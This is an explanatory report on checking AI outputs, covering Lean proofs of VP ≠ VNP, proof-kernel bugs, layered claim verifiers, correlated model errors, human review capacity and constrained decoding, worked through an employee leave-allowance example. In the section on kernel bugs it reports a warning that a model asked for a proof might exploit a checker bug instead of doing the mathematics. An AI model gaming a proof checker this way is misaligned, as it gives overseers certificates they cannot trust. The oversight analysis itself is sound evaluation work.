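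Solver verdicts are also easy to misread, because their meaning depends on whether the software added the claim or its opposite. In the leave example, the software added the claim of 25 days, so "unsatisfiable" meant that the claim was wrong. When it checked 20 days, it added the opposite of the claim, and the same verdict meant that 20 days was right.

Huang and Deng address this by having ordinary code derive the conclusion from the verdict. The leave software could insert 20 into a fixed sentence to produce "You get 20 days of annual leave this year." A model could still add an explanation, but the employer would need to check it separately.

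### Lean and the proof of VP ≠ VNP

In mathematics, AI models now often write the formal proof themselves. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require.

The conjecture concerns two formulas for square tables of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have more terms, but computers can still calculate the determinant quickly. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of operations for a table with *n* rows as

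exp(Ω(log<sup>4/3</sup> *n*)) in Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω(log<sup>5/4</sup> *n*)) in OpenAI's,

where Ω means "at least some constant times" for large *n*. A polynomial such as *n*<sup>10</sup> equals exp(10 log *n*). Since log<sup>4/3</sup> *n* eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*, the number of operations grows faster than any polynomial.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean code. OpenAI's proof also comes with Lean code. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Aaronson writes that the Lean versions certify correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

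Lean checks the proof's steps, so nobody has to follow all 73,000 lines to know that they are valid. But as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains, Lean can't determine whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. A person has to check that the code includes the right assumptions and definitions. For example, if the code had defined the allowed calculations without multiplication, it would be true but trivial that they can't compute the permanent efficiently.

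A reader needs to know exactly which statement of the conjecture the Lean code proves. Some number systems have "characteristic 2", meaning that 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The statement "The permanent is hard to compute in every number system" is therefore false. Anthropic's title, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", makes a different claim, which mathematicians can prove in characteristic 2 using another formula.

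### Reading the statement

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena Project, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, examines the code that accompanied OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. It reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" could think that the computer had checked the whole result.

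Xena also shows how a statement can go wrong in two lines of code. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a natural-looking Lean version also allows zero, which makes it false because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will reject any proof of it. This kind of mistake becomes apparent when nobody can complete the proof. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

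Reading a theorem's statement can mean reading thousands of lines of code that it depends on. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and considered the proof the strongest evidence that those definitions were right. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

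Someone also has to run the code to check a proof. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recommends searching the code for the word "sorry", which Lean uses as a placeholder for a missing proof. Any theorem that relies on a result marked "sorry" is unfinished, even if the rest of its proof is valid.

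### Checking ordinary answers in Lean

Few answers outside research mathematics come with a formal proof, but software can try to produce one afterwards. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, had GPT-4o translate each step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem into a Lean statement. A second program then tried to prove each statement. A step could have one of four outcomes:

- it needed no check, for example because it only repeated the question
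- the translation failed
- the translation succeeded and the program found a proof
- the translation succeeded but the program found no proof.

The last outcome doesn't show that the step is wrong, because the translation may have been faulty or the program may have stopped too soon. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the outcomes for all the steps into a score, then combined that with the score from an ordinary step-level verifier. This improved the choice among five candidate answers, but a high score is only an estimate, even if Lean has proved some of the steps.

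### Bugs in the proof checker

Lean's guarantee depends on its kernel working correctly. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says AI agents are very effective at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) warns that a model asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had not seen any model do this unprompted.

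The main defence against kernel bugs is to check the same proof with several independently written kernels, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now comes with four besides the official one. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. It also wrote a proof, which the official kernel checked, that everything con-leche accepts is consistent if standard set theory is. A fault in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still cause an error, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into another programming language. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

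A proof that passes several kernels is about as certain as anything in mathematics. The remaining risk is mostly in the statement.

### The case for symbolic checkers, and its limit

*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that neural networks, including language models, can't certify that any particular answer they give is correct. A model's accuracy is an average over many outputs, so even if it is right 99.9% of the time, its user doesn't know whether a given answer is among the other 0.1%. A program that tests the answer against explicit rules can determine whether it is.

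Their main evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a specialised network, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training, which had 31 to 42 digits filled in, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. A system that used a network to read the digits and a solver to fill in the rest always satisfied the rules for the digits it had read. Today's language models are much stronger than SATNet, but even a far better model would only succeed more often on average, without guaranteeing that any particular answer follows the rules.

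Kong and colleagues recommend symbolic checks when people can write the rules down precisely, checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, and mistakes have serious consequences. They don't argue that symbolic programs should find the answers. In the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, language models did the difficult search and Lean certified the result. Because the leave rule is so simple, checking an answer takes as much work as calculating it, and the employer's software might as well calculate the allowance directly.

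The certificate guarantees a correct answer only if the input is correct. If the Sudoku network misreads a 3 as an 8, the solver may correctly solve the wrong puzzle. If a model translates 98% of leave questions correctly, two in every 100 verdicts will rest on a faulty translation, and the certificates won't show which two. The overall reliability is then an average again, not a guarantee for each verdict. Taking the start date directly from a database avoids translating it, but a conversation in ordinary language always needs some translation.

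Claims about the world also need evidence that no proof can supply. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) therefore uses symbolic checks for rules that a program can decide, and a mixture of symbolic and neural methods for open-ended text, where it makes no comparable guarantee. A solver can prove that an employee who started on 1 June 2025 gets 20 days on 1 December 2026, but it takes the start date and the rule as given. If somebody in the personnel office typed 2024 instead of 2025, the solver will produce a valid proof that the employee gets 25 days.

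## Combining restrictions, verifiers and human reviewers

A wrong number of leave days will get past a solver given the wrong start date, a source check that reads an outdated page, or a filter that doesn't check facts. The leave assistant therefore needs several checks, ordered so that no later step undoes an earlier one.

### An order for the checks

For each question, the employer's software could take seven steps:

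1. Reason. The model works out the answer in ordinary language, with the leave rule and the employee's start date in its prompt.
2. Draft. The model writes a reply.
3. Check the claims. A verifier compares each one with the sources.
4. Check the rule. Ordinary code calculates the allowance from the payroll start date and the signed policy, then compares it with the number in the draft.
5. Format. Code puts the reply into the required form and copies the number into any field that another system will read.
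6. Filter. A content filter reads the finished text.
7. Deliver.

Formatting comes late so that it can't interfere with the reasoning. The filter runs after formatting because it has to check the text that the employee will see. Steps 3 and 4 can be swapped, and running the inexpensive date calculation first saves money whenever it rejects a draft. The code could write the whole answer if the employee only needed the number of days. The other steps are for everything else in a reply, such as an explanation or an answer about unpaid leave.

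A check applies only to the wording that was checked. For example, every claim in the draft "You get 25 days once you have two years' service" may pass, but if a length limit in step 5 then cuts it to "You get 25 days", the reply is false for an employee with 18 months' service. A filter that masks dates, or a model that rewrites the reply in a friendlier tone, can also make a true reply false. Any reply whose wording changes should therefore go back to step 3. Software can enforce this by comparing the final text with the last version that passed and blocking delivery if they differ. If code only copies the number 20 into a payroll field, confirming that the field contains 20 is enough.

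### What follows each verdict

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| The sources support every claim and the rule check agrees | Format, filter and deliver |
| A source contradicts a claim and gives the right value | Rewrite with that value, then check again |
| The sources don't settle a side remark, such as one about carrying leave over | Remove the remark, then check again |
| The sources don't settle the claim that answers the question | Abstain and tell the employee what is missing |
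| Two sources or two checks disagree, or a second rewrite fails | Pass to a person |
| The filter blocks the reply | Send a fixed message with a link to the relevant page |

The limit on rewrites matters because a model that keeps trying will eventually get a wrong answer past an imperfect verifier. Suppose the model gets a hard question wrong 90% of the time, and the verifier passes 20% of false answers and 90% of true ones. In every 100 attempts, the verifier passes 18 false answers and nine true ones. If the software retries until an answer passes, the employee gets a false answer two times out of three.

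### When most flagged claims are true

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The verifier catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The verifier is useful, since only 1.2% of the claims it passes are false, compared with 5% before. But only 40 of the 135 claims it flags, or 30%, are false. It flags four-fifths of the false claims and only a tenth of the true ones, but true claims are so much more common that they still make up most of those flagged.

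The problem gets worse as the model improves. If only ten of the 1,000 claims were false, the same verifier would flag eight of them along with 99 true ones, and a reviewer would find a real error in about one of every 13 flagged claims.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) is one of the few studies in which people checked every claim that the verifier flagged. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini rejected. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four search settings.

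The verifier's first pass flagged 606 claims, counting repeats, and only 284 of them (47%) contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 had support from some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines.

Flags can be much more reliable where errors are common. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%), an average of more than four per paper. But in a separate test, the checker missed 40% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted.

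Acting on a wrong flag can create an error. Masimov and colleagues grouped repeated flags into 160 distinct claims. Rewriting cleanly corrected 38 of the 59 false claims, but it also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected. At those rates, automatically rewriting the 135 flagged claims in the example would correct about 26 false claims and introduce errors into about 19 true ones. The leave assistant should therefore rewrite a claim only when the source supplies a definite replacement, such as the number of days in the signed policy.

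### Adding a second verifier

The employer could pass the remaining 865 claims to a second verifier that also catches 80% of false claims. If its errors are independent of the first verifier's, it will catch eight of the ten remaining false claims. If it makes the same errors, it will catch none.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. The share of false claims that both verifiers accept is

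*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each accepts and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With both shares at 20% and a correlation of 0.25, the result is 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 8%, or four of the original 50 false claims. That correlation is realistic, since it is about the average that they measured when pairs of open models judged claims as true or false.

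Models also tend to make the same mistake when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on questions about Colombian law. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small exploratory sample, that each model gives some of these shared wrong answers consistently. A wrong answer can therefore pass both a repeated-sampling check and a comparison of models from different companies.

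Correlated errors make large panels disappointing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or 2.6. All nine were wrong, meaning they disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The items were unusually hard because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree.

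Even pairwise correlations can understate how often models all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as voting, can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of these problems. Seventeen failures are too few for a precise estimate, and newer models may solve some of those problems.

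Choosing a second verifier from a different company helps only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between two models was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. In the leave example, the same fall in correlation would reduce the false claims that get past both verifiers from 4.9 to 4.1. Raising both verifiers' catch rates from 80% to 90%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would instead reduce them to 2.1.

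In contrast to these results, combining systems worked well in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The results differ because a majority vote discards an error that only one system noticed, while pooling keeps it. In the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

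Pooling also keeps every system's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If the leave assistant's second verifier also wrongly flags 10% of true claims, and all its errors are independent of the first's, the two will together flag nearly 230 claims, of which 48 are false. The seven planted errors that no system found were all omissions.

A second verifier helps most if it works differently from the first and uses different evidence. In the heart-disease study, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same passages and instructions as the first verifier, and it repeated 113 of the first verifier's 235 mistaken flags. Code that reads the start date from payroll can't misread a handbook passage the way a language model can.

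Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The employer gives both verifiers a claim and its opposite, such as "18 months is at least two years" and "18 months is less than two years". If both verifiers accept both statements, they share an error. Verifiers can pass this test and still share an error if both accept the false statement and reject the true one.

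### What a human reviewer needs

Regulators often expect people to catch what software misses. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who can detect and address anomalies, but it also cites researchers who doubt that such rules provide the intended protection. Reviewers help only if they have enough time, the right evidence, knowledge of the subject and the power to reject an answer.

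At three minutes each, the 135 flagged claims would take nearly seven hours to review. Reviewers with too many cases get tired and start approving them without looking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of this effect to argue that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five. The paper didn't observe real reviewers, so it doesn't show how many cases a person can handle.

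Sending people only the cases where verifiers disagree can save time. In the heart-disease study, a second verifier disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first had accepted. A doctor who didn't know the verdicts found errors in three of those 11, compared with two of 89 claims that both verifiers had accepted. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough that it makes sense to start with disputed claims. The employer should still have someone check a random sample of the rest, because verifiers can make the same mistake.

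Another way is to send human reviewers the cases where an AI fact-checker is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of judgments that matched that verdict.

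| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% right | 60.5% right |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% right | 71.3% right |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% right | 71.3% right |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where it had low confidence, so combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. When people reviewing those sentences could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing them its explanation, verdict and confidence as well made them rely on it too much. The employer's review screen should therefore show the employee's start date and the text of the rule, but hide the verifier's explanation, verdict and confidence at least until the reviewer has decided.

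The gain may be smaller in real use. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, and each human verdict combined the judgments of several people. The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared as the reviewers got more practice, so an employer would have to keep measuring whether its review screen helps.

Knowing the subject can protect reviewers from a verifier's misses. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games. When the AI had overlooked a defect, people using it judged correctly 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for people working without it. Giving the AI's users detailed information about defects raised their accuracy to 35.7%, but the AI's false alarms still misled them. For the leave assistant, a reviewer who knows that the two years must be complete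 is more likely to notice the rounding error than one who relies on flags.

Human review is only a formality if the reviewer can't stop an answer, so the software should hold each reply until the reviewer decides. Managers also shouldn't judge reviewers by how many replies they release. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment on AI-assisted social science in which the human researcher in charge could refuse to approve a study because of a design flaw. The experimenters counted such a refusal as a failure successfully contained. Counting it as a failed run would have made careful review look like poor performance.

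### Checking while the model writes

Some systems check claims during generation, which could save the cost of rewriting a finished reply. Their guarantees depend on whatever does the checking.

*Truth-Aware Decoding* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) applies constrained decoding to facts as well as formats. At each step, a program called an oracle marks the tokens that would keep the text consistent with a knowledge base (a stored collection of facts), and the software picks the most likely of those tokens. Alpay and Alakkad prove that the output will be consistent with the knowledge base if the oracle never wrongly approves a token. If the knowledge base contains the outdated leave rule, the system will therefore guarantee consistency with that rule.

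The proof also assumes that the oracle already exists, though building it is the hardest part. After the words "You get", the token "25" could begin a false reply to the employee with 18 months' service, or the true reply "You get 25 days once you have two years' service." An oracle that blocks "25" rules out that true reply, while one that allows it must catch the error later. Alpay and Alakkad acknowledge that an oracle that wrongly rejects some tokens will prevent the model from producing some true text.

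The paper's Lean code proves the consistency result from the stated assumptions. In the code's small demonstration, the knowledge base accepts any text without the token "filler", and the program generates "fact fact fact". A table in the paper shows accuracy rising from 72% to 89%, but those figures come from a hypothetical calculation and are not evidence of how well the method works.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks whole claims instead of tokens. A guardrail model scores the text for risk each time the main model seems to have finished a claim. If the risk is too high, the software deletes that claim and generates again from the end of the previous one. A conformal calculation on a set of test prompts gives an upper limit for the system's risk, with a chosen level of confidence.

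That limit applies to risk as the guardrail model scores it. If the guardrail gives a dangerous reply a risk of 2%, the calculation counts it as 2%. Kang and colleagues allow for a guardrail that detects hallucinations, but their experiments tested only harmful content. If the guardrail accepted false claims, as the verifier did in the leave example, the certificate would count them as low-risk.

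They also state a theorem that their basic method gives the same mix of outputs as generating complete replies and discarding those the guardrail rejects. This can't hold in general if the software goes back only one claim. Suppose half of a model's replies start with an opening that passes but is followed by a rejected second claim 99% of the time, and the other half start with an opening that is never followed by a rejected claim. Discarding whole replies would leave the first opening in about 1% of outputs. Going back one claim would leave it in half, because the software never reconsiders the opening.

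A system can also have "verified" in its name without checking its output. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) translates accounting rules into formal logic and puts them in the prompt of a model that answers financial questions. No solver tests the finished answer, so the rules are instructions that the model may fail to follow. Another language model judged 94.7% of the answers factually correct, compared with 90.4% without the rules. This is some evidence that the rules help, but it doesn't show that any particular answer is correct.

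### What to record

Suppose the employer tracks one number, the share of questions that end in a delivered reply. In November it turns on constrained decoding, and somebody adds an old handbook page that lets staff carry over five days. The assistant and the claim verifier both read the page:

| Per 1,000 questions | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant abstained | 30 | 5 |
| Reply failed the format check | 40 | 0 |
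| Claim or rule check stopped the reply | 50 | 10 |
| Filter blocked the reply for a policy violation | 10 | 10 |
| Software delivered the reply | 870 | 975 |
| False alarms: correct replies that a check or filter stopped | 15 | 12 |
| Delivered replies with a factual error | 9 | 70 |
| Delivered replies with a right answer but unsupported reasoning | 20 | 20 |

The pass rate has risen from 87% to 97.5%. Part of the rise is a real improvement, because format failures have disappeared. But the share of delivered replies with a factual error has also risen, from 1% to 7%, because the assistant now answers questions about carrying over leave that it used to decline.

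The software can log the first five rows itself. For the last three, a person must check samples of delivered and stopped replies against the current rule. The person should also look for policy violations that the filter missed, since the log contains only the ones the filter caught.

False alarms need their own row because reducing misses can increase them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that audit other systems' work. Giving them a detailed record of how the work was done cut the share of flawed items they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised false alarms on correct items from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. An employer can't work out that ratio from a single accuracy figure.

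Each row can also hide differences between subjects. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that most of the AI systems it tested on scientific papers had low false-alarm rates overall. But among the leading systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% were false in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. The employer should likewise separate questions about annual leave, sick leave and carrying days over.

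Masimov and colleagues report, as the main result of their heart-disease study, that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. From the doctor's blind review, they separately estimate that 3.2% of the claims the verifier accepted were wrong, or about 450 claims across 1,920 answers. Most of these errors probably stayed in the final answers, because the rewriting step was meant to change only rejected claims. That would be nearly one wrong claim for every four answers, although the sample was small and the true number could be less than a quarter of this estimate or more than twice as high.
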